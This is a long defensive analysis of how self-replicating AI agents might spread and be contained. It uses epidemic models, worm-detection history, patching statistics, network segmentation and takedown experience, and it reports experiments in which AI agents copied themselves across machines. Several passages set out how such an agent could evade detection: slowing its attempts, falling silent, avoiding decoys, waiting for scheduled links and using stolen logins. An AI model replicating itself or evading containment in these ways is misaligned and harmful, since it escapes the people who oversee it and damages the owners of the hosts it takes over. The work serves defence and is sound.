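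They tested the idea on simulated worms whose remaining bytes were completely random. For an attack on the Apache web server, the longest string common to all the samples also appeared in 92.5% of innocent web traffic, while the best single string appeared in 0.008%. A signature requiring all the fragments in the right order matched 0.0008%, which was one connection out of about 125,000. For an attack on a name server, the combined signature matched none of a million innocent connections. Each combined signature caught every sample of its worm.

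Polygraph needs at least three samples of the same attack, because the signatures it produced from two were so specific that they missed every later attack. Producing a signature took from under 10 seconds to nearly 10 minutes, depending on the method and on how much innocent traffic had to be separated out. That could be too slow for Slammer, but an agent would take about that long just to study its next target.

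The harder problem is that an agent may not attack the same flaw three times. In the Toronto experiment, the machines had many different weaknesses, and each software flaw would have needed its own signature. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) went further in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* and derived signatures from the flaw itself, so that they match every way of exploiting it. Such a signature should stop a differently written attack on the same flaw, but it leaves other flaws open. A login with a stolen password is valid input, so neither kind of signature applies to it.

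Part of an agent does stay the same, however. Each copy installs a harness and usually the same weights, so software on the host might recognise those files after a break-in. The weights of a public model are poor evidence of a break-in, because many people have them for legitimate reasons. The harness is better evidence, although the Toronto agent sometimes rewrote its own code, so a signature for the old version might miss the new one.

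### Alerts that prove themselves

A defence shared between organisations also needs a way to stop false alerts. If one company's alert made thousands of others block traffic, a mistaken or malicious alert could do as much damage as a worm.

*Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) solved this with alerts that a machine can check without trusting the sender. When a detector catches an attack, it sends an alert containing the messages that caused the attack and where in those messages the attacker gained control. The alert for Slammer was 457 bytes long. The receiving machine replaces the attacker's part of the messages with a call to a harmless test function, then replays them against a copy of its own software in an isolated virtual machine. If the function runs, the flaw is real and the machine builds a filter for it.

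This check produces no false positives, because it succeeds only if the messages take control of the program. It can miss real attacks, such as those that depend on the timing of events inside the program. The check takes about as long as the attack itself, so the method can be quick enough for fast worms. Costa and colleagues tested the method on Slammer, Code Red and Blaster.

An alert that took 10 minutes to reach everyone would still arrive well before an agent finished a 54-minute hop, so the speed of alerts would hardly be a concern. But each alert covers only one flaw in one program, and Vigilante's three kinds of alert all concern attacks that seize control of a program through the messages it receives. They don't cover the use of default or stolen passwords.

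### False alarms and short quarantines

Detectors that look for unusual behaviour can catch unknown programs, but they make more mistakes than a proof does. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 machines are infected. A detector catches all 10 but also flags healthy machines at the 1.2% rate that Jung and colleagues found at Berkeley. It raises about 130 alarms, of which about 8% are real. Checking every flagged machine at half an hour each takes more than 60 hours, and the healthy ones stay offline in the meantime.

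Weaver and colleagues' method did better when they applied it to outgoing traffic from the Berkeley laboratory's 6,000 machines. In 72 minutes, three machines exceeded a count of 10, and none of them was infected. If three different machines did so every 72 minutes, there would be 60 false alarms a day. Most of the alarms came from misconfigured machines or from services that routinely contact many others, which an administrator can exempt. However, the device can no longer stop a worm that spreads through an exempted service.

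The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the defence blocks. At Polygraph's false-alarm rate of 0.0008%, a web server that handles 10 million requests a day would wrongly drop about 80 of them. Many of those users would try again, but cutting off a hospital's patient database for an hour would be much worse.

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, accept more false alarms and make each one cheap. Their system isolates a machine as soon as it looks suspicious and releases it automatically after a short time T, whether or not anyone has checked it. If the detector flags an active infected machine at a rate λ₁, the share of infected machines in isolation at any moment is

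λ₁T / (1 + λ₁T)

The same formula, with the false-alarm rate λ₂ in place of λ₁, gives the share of healthy machines in isolation.

Zou and colleagues give the example of a worm like Slammer. The detector takes five seconds on average to flag an infected machine, and each isolation lasts 10 seconds, so λ₁T is 2 and two-thirds of infected machines are in isolation at any time. The worm's growth rate falls to a third, and its doubling time rises from 10 seconds to 30. A healthy machine has two false alarms a day and loses 20 seconds of network access. Their simulations confirmed the slowdown. Quarantine would delay Slammer by a few minutes, and it would stop a worm whose R was below 3 without it.

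The scheme disrupts healthy machines so little because the detector flags an infected machine thousands of times as often as a healthy one. If it instead took a day on average to detect an agent, each isolation would have to last two days to keep two-thirds of the copies isolated. With two false alarms a day, healthy machines would spend 80% of their time cut off. With one false alarm a month, they would still be cut off 6% of the time, which few companies would accept. Blocking only the suspicious type of traffic, as Zou and colleagues suggest, would make this more bearable.

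### What an agent would reveal

| Defence | What it looks for | What it could see of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed-connection test | First contacts that fail | Blind searching, but little if the agent uses local records |
| Rate-based test | Many new contacts in a short time | Very little once the agent has a list of targets |
| Combined signature | Fixed bytes in attacks on one flaw | Repeated attacks on that flaw, but no stolen logins |
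| Self-certifying alert | Messages that take control of a program | One flaw at a time, but no stolen logins |
| Decoy | Any contact with a machine that nobody uses | Every attempt on the decoy |
| GPU and model-server monitoring | New models running, and machines that query them | The copy's own reasoning |

The detectors in the first four rows look for traces worms leave because they are fast or repetitive. Decoys and GPU monitoring seem more promising for agents, which have to attack machines and run a model somewhere.

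A decoy is a machine or program with no legitimate users, so almost any contact with it is suspicious. Costa and colleagues suggest that a computer with no need for a database could run a specially instrumented one just to detect attacks. Suppose a network has 33 real machines and three decoys, and the agent can't tell them apart and attacks them in random order. On average, it attacks 33/(3 + 1), or about eight, real machines before it first touches a decoy. At the Toronto agent's success rate of 39% per attempt, it would have made about three new copies by then. With 10 decoys, it would have made about one. An agent that chose its targets from records of real traffic might rarely meet a decoy, unless defenders also put the decoys' names and logins in those records.

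A working model is also hard to hide from the owner of the hardware. The 54-gigabyte model from the Palisade chain takes up most of an 80-gigabyte GPU while it runs. That would stand out on a GPU that should be idle, but not on a shared research cluster, where loading a model of that size is normal. In the Toronto design, infected machines without a GPU send hundreds of requests per target to one that has a GPU. A printer or camera has no ordinary reason to send that many requests to a model server, so even a simple rule might catch this with few false alarms.

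Nobody seems to have published how often decoys or GPU monitoring catch a replicating agent, and neither the Palisade nor the Toronto experiments ran intrusion detection software. Guan and colleagues list detection among the defences that still need research. They plan to release their test network, which would let others run the same agent-like attacks against real detectors.

### Speed against stealth

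The missing detection rate matters because it can decide whether an outbreak grows. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a working copy, counting attempts on unsuitable hosts. Let d be the chance that an attempt leads defenders to cut off the copy that made it. A copy then makes 1/d attempts on average before defenders stop it, so

R = p/d

If detection also makes the last attempt fail, R is p(1 − d)/d, which is close to p/d when d is small. Time doesn't appear in the formula, so waiting longer between attempts raises an agent's R only if it makes each attempt less noticeable. Waiting also slows the agent's spread.

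Defenders also find some copies in ways that have nothing to do with new attempts, such as routine checks or an owner who notices a slow machine. If this happens at a steady rate δ and a copy makes a attempts per day, it produces ap copies a day and runs a daily risk of ad + δ. So

R = ap / (ad + δ) = p / (d + δ/a)

Slowing down now has a disadvantage for the copy. As a falls, δ/a rises, because the copy is exposed to routine discovery for longer per attempt.

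This example uses the base case again, in which one host in 10 is suitable and a third of attempts on suitable hosts succeed, so p is 3.3%. Routine checks remove half of all copies in 10 days. The detection chances below are invented, on the assumption that each slower pace makes attempts less noticeable.

| Time per attempt | Detection chance per attempt | R | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes | 2% | 1.5 | 2.4 days |
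| 3.6 hours | 1% | 1.6 | 8 days |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 0.45 | Shrinks |

If an agent tries to copy itself a quarter as often and this halves its risk of detection, R rises slightly, but the outbreak takes more than three times as long to double. At one attempt a day, the agent is even harder to notice, but it dies out because routine checks find its copies before they make enough new ones.

Defenders can therefore respond to a quiet agent by checking machines more often. If routine checks removed half of the copies within 4.4 days instead of 10, the agent in the second row would die out. The faster agent in the first row would die out only if that time fell below two days. At that pace, raising the detection chance from 2% to a little over 3% would be about as effective.

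The required detection chance is much higher where nearly every machine is vulnerable. The Toronto agent made a new copy in 39% of its attempts, so detection alone would have had to catch about 40% of them. If only one host in 20 had been vulnerable, catching 2% would have been enough. The formula also assumes that a detection removes one copy. If investigators follow the copy's connections back to a shared GPU host, one detection may disable many copies. If they find the victim but don't trace the attacker, the detection doesn't count towards d.

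A single average can hide large differences between networks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a made-up example with two classes of AI agents that can infect each other. Within each class, an infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so either class alone would be safe. Infections passing between the classes raise the overall growth factor to 1.092 per generation, so the outbreak slowly grows. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store lowers the factor to 0.381. A well-monitored company that exchanges logins and files with a poorly monitored supplier could be in a similar position.

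A program's copies would also be much harder to find once they stopped spreading, because defenders usually identify infected machines by their continuing attempts to spread. In *Self-Stopping Worms* (2005), Ma, Voelker and Savage showed that a worm's copies could fall silent after the worm had taken most of the vulnerable hosts. In the formula, a would then drop to zero, leaving only δ. If half the copies disappeared every 10 days, 1,000 silent copies would take about 100 days to fall to one, and probably longer, because the hosts' owners would have less to notice. Traffic records from when the program was still spreading would show which machines it had contacted.

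## Patching and dividing networks

Patching reduces the number of hosts a copy can take over, and segmentation limits how many it can reach. Unlike quarantine, which acts on copies that are already running, both can be in place before the first copy arrives, and they work even if nobody notices the copy.

### How many hosts must be immune

Suppose that patching makes a share v of the susceptible hosts immune, spread evenly over the network. A copy that would have made R new copies now makes only R(1 − v), because the rest of its attempts land on immune hosts. The outbreak shrinks if R(1 − v) is below 1, which means

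v > 1 − 1/R

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out what share of people to vaccinate. If R is 2, half the hosts must be immune. In the earlier base case R is about 13, so 92% must be immune. If every host an agent tries is suitable, R is 129 and over 99% must be immune.

Patching that falls short of the threshold still slows the spread. In the base case, making 80% of the suitable hosts immune would lengthen the doubling time from 21 hours to 6.4 days. But this assumes that a copy spends as much time on an immune host as on any other. An agent that can tell from a version number that a host is patched will skip it, and then the share of hosts that must be immune to stop the spread is higher than 1 − 1/R.

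Code Red would have been very hard to stop by patching. If each copy had lasted a day before someone restarted its host, the growth rates measured in July 2001 would give an R of about 40, and about 97.5% of hosts would have needed the patch to stop the worm.

### How fast people patch

Microsoft released the fix for Code Red's flaw on 26 June 2001, 23 days before the main outbreak. Moore and colleagues, who each day probed 10,000 randomly chosen machines that had been infected in July, found that the share with the patch rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned on 1 August, although news reports had predicted its return. On 14 August the share was 66% in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but 20% in Korea and 13% in China. All these machines had been unpatched when the worm infected them in July, so the patched share of all machines with the flaw was presumably higher.

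When WannaCry spread, a fix for the flaw it used had been available for about two months. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) suggest that many potential victims had installed the fix by then, but they give no figure. They cite an estimate by the security company Kryptos Logic that the worm's kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. Even if that estimate counts some machines many times, a great many were still vulnerable.

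More recent figures vary widely. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Owners of Microsoft Exchange mail servers patched much faster in 2021, when attackers were already breaking in. The last column below is 1/(1 − v), the R at which an outbreak relying on that one flaw would just stop growing.

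| Machines | Time | Share patched | Highest R it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red's July victims | 36 days after the fix | 32% | 1.5 |
| The same machines | Later in August | 64% | 2.8 |
| Exchange servers, 2021 | 10 days after the fix | 80% | 5 |
| Exchange servers, 2021 | 23 days after the fix | 92% | 12.5 |
| Known exploited flaws, 2026 | 87 days | 50% | 2 |

Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of machines running widely used software now get a patch within two weeks to three months. The Moody's median suggests that this estimate is optimistic for many companies, which often test patches before installing them.

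Even so, patching has worked well against worms with fixed attacks. When Microsoft changed the default update settings of Windows XP in 2004, the share of up-to-date users rose from 5% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms from 1999 onwards, and only WannaCry and NotPetya came after 2008. They credit better patching and email filtering for much of the decline.

### The time before an attack

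A patch protects only the machines that have it when the attack comes, and attacks now come sooner. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that in 2025 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of seven days before its patch was released. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average was 63 days after release in 2018 and one day before it in 2024. These averages cover only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used in secret for months can be enough to put the average before the release date.

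The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. The number of serious flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). If owners patch at a steady rate with a median of 87 days, only about 5% of machines have the patch after a week. If they patched as fast as the Exchange owners did, about two-thirds of machines would have it by then.

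*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how quickly AI agents can use a new flaw. In August, one operator set a few hundred agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack print-management servers through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents wrote the attacks themselves and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The campaign reached 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The account does not describe the agents copying themselves, but a replicating agent could use the same method.

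The Toronto agent's results on three newly disclosed flaws, which it exploited in 41 of 67 attempts, point in the same direction. Guan and colleagues report 28 successes in 40 attempts on two Linux flaws that give administrator rights to someone already on the machine. The third flaw, in a program for writing and running code, lets an attacker in over the network. The agent succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts on that flaw, and this 48% rate is more relevant to spread between machines. Copies with this ability could start exploiting a new flaw while already running, which would make hosts that were immune the day before susceptible again.

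Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched also protects less than it used to. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpatched flaw from little more than a rumour about what it involved.

### Many ways into one host

A worm that relies on one flaw fails on every host where someone has fixed it. An agent fails only if someone has fixed every weakness it can use. Suppose that a host has n weaknesses and that each is fixed with probability c, independently of the others. The chance that the host is closed is cⁿ, so the share still open is

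1 − cⁿ

If an agent can use any of five weaknesses, and each has a 90% chance of being fixed on a given host, 41% of hosts (1 − 0.9⁵) would still be open to it. Only 10% would be open to a worm that used just one of the five. Patching at that rate could stop the agent from spreading only if its R was no higher than 2.4 before patching. To reach the 92% immunity that the base case requires, owners would have to fix each weakness on 98.4% of hosts.

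The calculation assumes that an agent can exploit any remaining weakness, which overstates what a weak agent could do. If an agent could exploit only half of the weaknesses it met, the open share would be 23%, though retries would raise it back towards 41%.

Patches also don't fix default passwords and other setup mistakes. With every host weighted equally, the Toronto agent exploited 52% of the documented software flaws it faced and 55% of the setup mistakes. It could therefore often have broken into a machine that was fully patched but badly configured.

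The main objection to the 41% figure is that weaknesses aren't independent. One reused password may open five services, and changing it secures all five. Careful administrators also tend to fix every weakness, while careless ones tend to fix none. If 90% of hosts had all five fixes and the rest had none, only 10% would be open, the same as with a single weakness. If three of the five weaknesses were logins that shared one password, there would be three independent things to fix, and 27% of hosts would stay open.

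There is some evidence for shared causes. *Code Red: Blessing in Disguise?* (2001) reports a survey by the internet company Netcraft in which the share of servers with administration pages open to the public fell from 35% in June to 10% in August. Code Red did not use those pages, but the scare led many owners to patch for the first time, and they closed other gaps while patching. ISACA's *AI Has Squeezed the Vulnerability Exploitation Clock* (2026) likewise recommends removing whole groups of weaknesses instead of patching them one by one.

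The objection is strong for passwords and default settings, but weaker for flaws in unrelated programs, because each needs its own patch. The true share of five-weakness hosts left open probably lies between 10% and 41%. These would also tend to be neglected hosts, where an agent has several ways in and nobody is watching.

### AI that finds and fixes flaws

Defenders can use the same models. Halstead and Righetti report that in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, it found 22 flaws, 14 of them serious, which was about a fifth as many serious flaws as Mozilla had fixed in the previous year. Claude Mythos then found thousands of unknown flaws across all the major operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic initially gave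 Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations, to give defenders a head start.

However, AI models can now both find flaws and exploit them. Opus 4.6 turned the Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. Mythos did so 181 times. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, so once it is released, defenders have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

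AI helps attackers and defenders find flaws faster, and it speeds up writing both attacks and patches. It does much less to speed up installing patches, which accounts for most of the delay. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect a more capable model to raise the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months after its release. Defenders may gain after perhaps six to twelve months, as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions. That would do little for cameras and routers that never get updates.

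Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their agent for defense, so that it finds and fixes weaknesses in a company's own network. This would help most with configuration mistakes, which software makers can't patch.

### What experts expected

Halstead and Righetti also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey people on how much AI would add to the risk from worms that destroy or encrypt data. They paid each participant about $700. In the first round, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and eight cybersecurity experts took part. Each received a 16-page background paper that left out the researchers' own estimates.

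The questions concerned what the report calls an elite exploit, an attack that works on very widely used software, needs no action by the victim and gives extensive control of the machine. Participants had to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months, using open-weight models without safeguards. They then estimated the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026.

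The median expert put the chance at 41%, 3.5 times that group's estimate without further progress in AI. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, a threefold increase. The estimates without AI progress were therefore about 12% and 5%. According to the report, only NotPetya has done damage on that scale since 2009, a rate of about 6% a year. The superforecasters' estimate without AI progress was closer to that historical rate than the experts' was.

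Eight experts is a very small sample, and the researchers chose them because they were easy to reach. Some had also commented on drafts of the report. The agreement that the risk would roughly triple is more informative than either percentage. But the estimates concern people who use AI to write a worm, not agents that carry their own models, so they aren't a forecast for replicating agents.

Participants disagreed much more about safeguards. One option kept the model on its developer's servers and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Another gave selected defenders unrestricted access for four months and then released the weights to everyone. The median participant in each group thought either option would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but estimates of how much varied widely. Some objected that skilled attackers would get around refusals or steal the weights. Others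 thought four months was too short or that the later release would undo the benefit.

The dispute over the four months depends partly on patching speed. If machines are patched at a steady rate, with a median of 87 days, about 62% would have a given patch after four months, even if it were ready on the first day. If Halstead and Righetti are right that 90% of machines get patches within three months, the same head start would leave many more machines patched.

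The median participants expected AI to reach the imagined level around 2030 or later. But Halstead and Righetti now say it is hard to rule out that a model like Mythos would already reach it if released openly and without safeguards.

### Dividing a network

*Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that Symantec's Dick O'Brien advises organisations to assume attackers will exploit a flaw before defenders can patch it. The main concern is then where an intruder can go next.

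An outbreak dies out quickly if it is below the eigenvalue threshold, meaning that βλ is less than δ, where β is the infection rate along each link, δ is the cure rate and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the contact graph. Removing a link never raises λ, and always lowers it if the network is connected.

Take 20 hosts that can all reach each other, so that λ is 19. Now divide them into two subnets of ten and allow only one connection between them, from one host in the first subnet to one in the second. By symmetry, the eigenvector has one value x for the two bridge hosts and another value y for the other 18:

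λx = 9y + x

λy = 8y + x

The second equation gives x = (λ − 8)y. Putting this into the first gives λ² − 9λ − 1 = 0, so λ is 9.11. Without the bridge it would be 9. If β is 10% of δ, dividing the network lowers βλ/δ from 1.9 to 0.91, which is below the threshold.

The bridge hardly changes λ, but it still matters if each subnet is above the threshold by itself. If β is 20% of δ, an outbreak can last in one subnet. Each time the bridge host is infected, it has a one in six chance of infecting its partner before someone cleans it, so the outbreak will probably cross eventually.

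This example also assumes that β stays the same when there are fewer links, which suits a worm that wastes attempts on hosts it can't reach. An agent that knows which hosts it can reach will divide the same number of attempts among fewer hosts. If it makes *a* attempts per day, each with probability *p* of success, and divides them among *m* hosts, then β is *ap/m*. In a fully connected subnet λ is *m*, so βλ is *ap*, whatever the size of the subnet. Segmentation therefore makes such an agent run out of hosts sooner but doesn't slow its initial spread.

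For an agent of this kind, counting subnets makes more sense than counting hosts. Suppose each infected subnet has permitted connections to three further subnets, and the agent has a 40% chance of crossing each one. Each subnet then infects 1.2 others on average, and the outbreak spreads through the company. Removing one connection from each subnet lowers the average to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out after a few subnets.

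Segmentation can also cut copies off from the model they depend on. In the Toronto design, a firewall that stops printers from contacting GPU servers would leave a copy on a printer unable to choose its next action, unless it found another route.

NotPetya showed how much damage a worm can do without such barriers. According to Halstead and Righetti, it entered the shipping company Maersk through one computer in Ukraine that ran the MEDoc accounting program, and nearly wiped all the company's data. One backup copy of the central login system survived because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline.

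### Stolen logins as hidden links

A firewall's rules show which machines may connect, but not which ones an intruder can log in to. A stolen password can let an intruder in through a permitted connection that would otherwise be harmless. The table continues the example of 20 hosts in two subnets, with β again at 10% of δ.

| Network | λ | βλ/δ |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 19 | 1.9 |
| Two subnets, one bridge | 9.11 | 0.91 |
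| Two subnets, plus a management server with logins to and from all 20 hosts | 10.84 | 1.08 |
| Two subnets, one password that opens every host, and a firewall that lets logins through | 19 | 1.9 |

The management server alone brings the network back above the threshold, and the shared password removes all the benefit of dividing it. NotPetya's use of administrators' credentials closely resembled the case in the last row.

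Such links can also appear during an outbreak, as they did whenever the Toronto agent found one host's password on another. Credential attacks were among that agent's less successful, with success rates between 34% and 49%, because they depended on a copy having already found the right password.

Links of this kind also exist between companies. Kutscher describes attackers who break into a software supplier, steal the digital keys it holds and use them to enter its customers' systems. Attackers first got in through exploits in only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025, so perfect patching would have left most of the other routes open. Kutscher recommends strict limits on access to management systems, and backups that don't depend on the company's main login system. In the example, that means removing the third row's server, or at least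 most of its links, from the contact graph. Giving each subnet its own administrator passwords would deal with the fourth row.

### Links that come and go

A network map can be wrong because some connections exist only part of the time. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) gives an example with four machines, numbered 0 to 3, where a defender wants to separate 0 and 1 from 2 and 3. At even steps the live links are 0–1 and 2–3. At odd steps they are 0–2 and 1–3. A defender who looks at an even step sees no links between the two groups and blocks nothing, yet a program can get from machine 0 to machine 3 in two steps by way of machine 1.

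In a larger version with 16,384 machines and a cycle of 14 steps, no link crosses the divide 93% of the time, but a defender would have to block 8,192 links to keep the halves apart permanently. A defender who watches for w steps and blocks every link that crosses has a w/14 chance of containing the spread. A defender who knows the schedule need only block each link while it is live, which takes 585 blocks on average, but this defence fails completely if the defender's clock is one step off.

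This wiring pattern comes from Takashita's earlier work on cheaper language models. A snapshot of the internet misses far less. Excluding growth, monthly records of connections between the internet's main networks from 2024 to 2026 show only about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many links over the whole period as in one snapshot. Company networks may differ from both, but many have scheduled connections. If a backup link between two subnets opens for one hour a week, a day of monitoring has about a one in seven chance of catching it. An agent could wait for the link to open, and an hour is long enough for one of Palisade's 54-minute hops.

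Takashita proposes working out containment from the connections the rules permit instead of from observed traffic. In a test on a trading program with eight planted holes, checking every permitted path found all eight, while the previously used list of forbidden terms found two. The same check on a company network would find the weekly backup link on any day of the week. It would find the links a stolen password opens only if the map also recorded which logins work on which machines, and few companies keep a complete list of these.

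## Removing copies that are already running

Patching a host or closing a link does not remove copies that are already running. Someone has to find each infected machine and delete the program. The estimates so far assumed that half of the copies disappear every 10 days, but some past outbreaks lasted much longer than that.

### How earlier outbreaks ended

WannaCry stopped because of a check that its creators probably included for another reason. Each new copy tried to open a web address made of a long string of meaningless letters, and quit if it got a response. The creators may have wanted to detect the isolated systems in which analysts study malware, some of which respond to every request. Nobody owned the address until the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered it to track the worm on 12 May 2017, the day the outbreak began. New copies then shut themselves down, except those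 that couldn't reach the address. Registering it did not fix the flaw that the worm exploited. Someone who releases an agent that copies itself can leave such a check out.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008. Each copy generated a daily list of 250 web domains to check for new instructions, and a coalition called the Conficker Working Group registered or blocked those domains in advance. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 domains a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. The group still kept them from making much use of the worm, but the machines stayed infected. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over the domains, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

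If Conficker was on about six million machines at its peak, a mid-range estimate, that number then halved roughly every 28 months. The table applies three removal speeds to the base-case agent, which tries to copy itself to a host every 54 minutes, when one host in 10 is suitable.

| Time for half of the copies to disappear | Where that speed comes from | R of the base-case agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Witty, which damaged its own hosts | 0.6 |
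| 10 days | Median time for companies to detect an intrusion | 13 |
| 28 months | Conficker, after defenders took over its domains | 1,100 |

Conficker's victims had little reason to act, because the worm did them no obvious harm. A data-centre GPU rents for $720 to $1,440 a month, so its owner is more likely to notice and care if a copy of an AI agent takes it over. The owner of an infected TV box may never check it if it still plays films.

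Kimwolf infected millions of such household devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. It grew out of an older botnet, Aisuru, in October 2025, and could reach devices behind a home router. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reports that on 2 January 2026 the company Synthient published the flaw that had let Kimwolf spread rapidly. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied its method and competed for the same devices. On 19 March, US authorities working with Canada and Germany seized domains and servers used by Kimwolf and three rivals. The four botnets had together infected more than three million devices.

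In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, according to a later report by KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Neither report gives a count of cleaned devices, so we can't use them to compare Kimwolf's decay rate with Conficker's. Seizing a server doesn't remove the malware from a TV box or fix the weakness that let it in.

The seizure came 76 days after Synthient's disclosure. An agent that doubled every three days would double 25 times in that time, turning one copy into 33 million if there were enough suitable devices. Takedowns are slow partly because many parties have to cooperate. Nearly two dozen technology companies helped with the Kimwolf operation, and the Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes another takedown involving four countries, the security company CrowdStrike and the non-profit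 Shadowserver Foundation.

### Regrowth after a clean-up

Suppose that an operation deletes 99% of an agent's copies in a day. In the SIS model, the infected share of hosts had settled at 1 − 1/R, and the operation reduces it to a hundredth of that. But it doesn't change the infection rate K or the everyday removal rate δ, so R is what it was before. If i* is the old level and r = K − δ, the infected share after t days is

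i(t) = i* / (1 + 99e^(−rt))

If defenders delete 99% of the copies, the population is back to half its old level when 99e^(−rt) equals 1, which takes 6.6 doubling times (log₂ 99). Deleting 99.99% only lengthens this to 13.3.

| Agent | Doubling time | Half the old level after removing 99% | Half the old level after removing 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 54-minute hop succeeds | 54 minutes | 6 hours | 12 hours |
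| Base case | 21 hours | 6 days | 12 days |
| Household devices | 3 days | 20 days | 40 days |

Copies that survive removal rarely die out by chance. If copies have random lifetimes, one survivor's line dies out with probability 1/R, so with an R of 13, a single missed copy restarts the outbreak 92% of the time. Even with an R of 1.3, the chance that the lines of 100 survivors all die out is about one in 250 billion.

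Defenders can repeat the operation. If each one removes a share c of the copies and T days pass between operations, the outbreak shrinks over time when

(1 − c) × e^(rT) < 1

For the base-case agent, removing 99% of the running copies every five days would be enough. Removing half would be enough only if defenders did it more often than once every 21 hours.

This assumes that each operation misses a random 1% of copies. In practice, defenders may keep missing the same machines, for example those of owners who ignore warnings. Suppose that they instantly delete every copy except on a share h of suitable hosts that they never check. Each copy on those hosts still produces R working copies, but only a share h of them survive, so the outbreak continues if

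R × h > 1

With an R of 13, the agent keeps spreading if defenders leave more than about 8% of suitable hosts unchecked. If copies on the unchecked hosts last as long as Conficker did, R is about 1,100, and leaving one suitable host in 1,100 unchecked is enough to sustain the spread. Checking a neglected group of machines could therefore help more than finding a few more copies where defenders already look.

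A clean-up works better if it also fixes the weakness that let the agent in, because that lowers R as well as the number of copies. If defenders only delete the program, the same agent can return to the machine the next day.

### Who can switch off a copy

Taking over Conficker's domains left its machines infected but mostly idle, because they depended on outside orders. An AI agent carries its instructions with it, and Air and colleagues point out that a copy with its own weights needs nothing from outside after the transfer. Seizing a domain would achieve little unless the copies shared something, such as a list of stolen passwords or a model running on one GPU host.

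Several other parties can stop a copy, but each can see only some of them.

| Who | Copies they can see | What they can do | Copies they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and GPU providers | Those on their own machines | Stop the machine or close the account | Those on anyone else's hardware |
| Internet providers | Those that scan or upload heavily | Throttle or disconnect the customer | Those spreading inside one network |
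| Device makers | Those on devices they still support | Send an update that removes the program | Those on abandoned or off-brand devices |
| Model libraries | Those that download weights | Refuse the download | Those that already have the weights |
| Companies that run closed models | Those that send them requests | Close the account | Those running open-weight models |
| Payment firms | Those that rent hardware | Freeze the money | Those on stolen hardware |

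Cloud providers have the most direct power, because they can stop a machine without logging in to it. But they have trouble knowing which machine to stop, because ordinary AI customers also move large files and load models onto GPUs. The Palisade copies used several transfer methods and varied their folders and start-up scripts, so a removal tool couldn't search for a single setup.

Internet providers could look for household devices that suddenly transfer several gigabytes, a defence that 量子位 describes in its account of the Anthropic study. On a TV box, large uploads are a better sign of copying than large downloads, because a film can be as large as a small model but few people send gigabytes from a television. However, boxes on the same home network can exchange pieces of a model without using the provider's connection.

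量子位 also mentions a British law against weak default passwords. Such a law means fewer new devices are vulnerable, but it doesn't remove malware from old ones. Many cheap Android boxes never get security updates, so their makers may have no practical way to remove malware from them.

The companies that run closed models can stop OpenClaw-type agents by closing the accounts the agents use. *Personality self-replicators* gives the size of the text files that define such an agent as about 50 kilobytes. Finding every copy of files that small would be hopeless. Closing accounts is more practical because there are far fewer model companies than computers.

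Closing accounts might do little against small models that already run on stolen devices. In a test that 量子位 describes, Zhou and Freeman let a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, query the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 when it got stuck setting up a model. This made no difference because the small model couldn't come up with useful questions. Such a copy would lose little if Anthropic closed its account.

### Programs that hunt other programs

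Some people have tried to remove worms with other worms. Welchia, released in August 2003, entered Windows machines through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but before then the heavy traffic from its search for more machines disrupted networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet.

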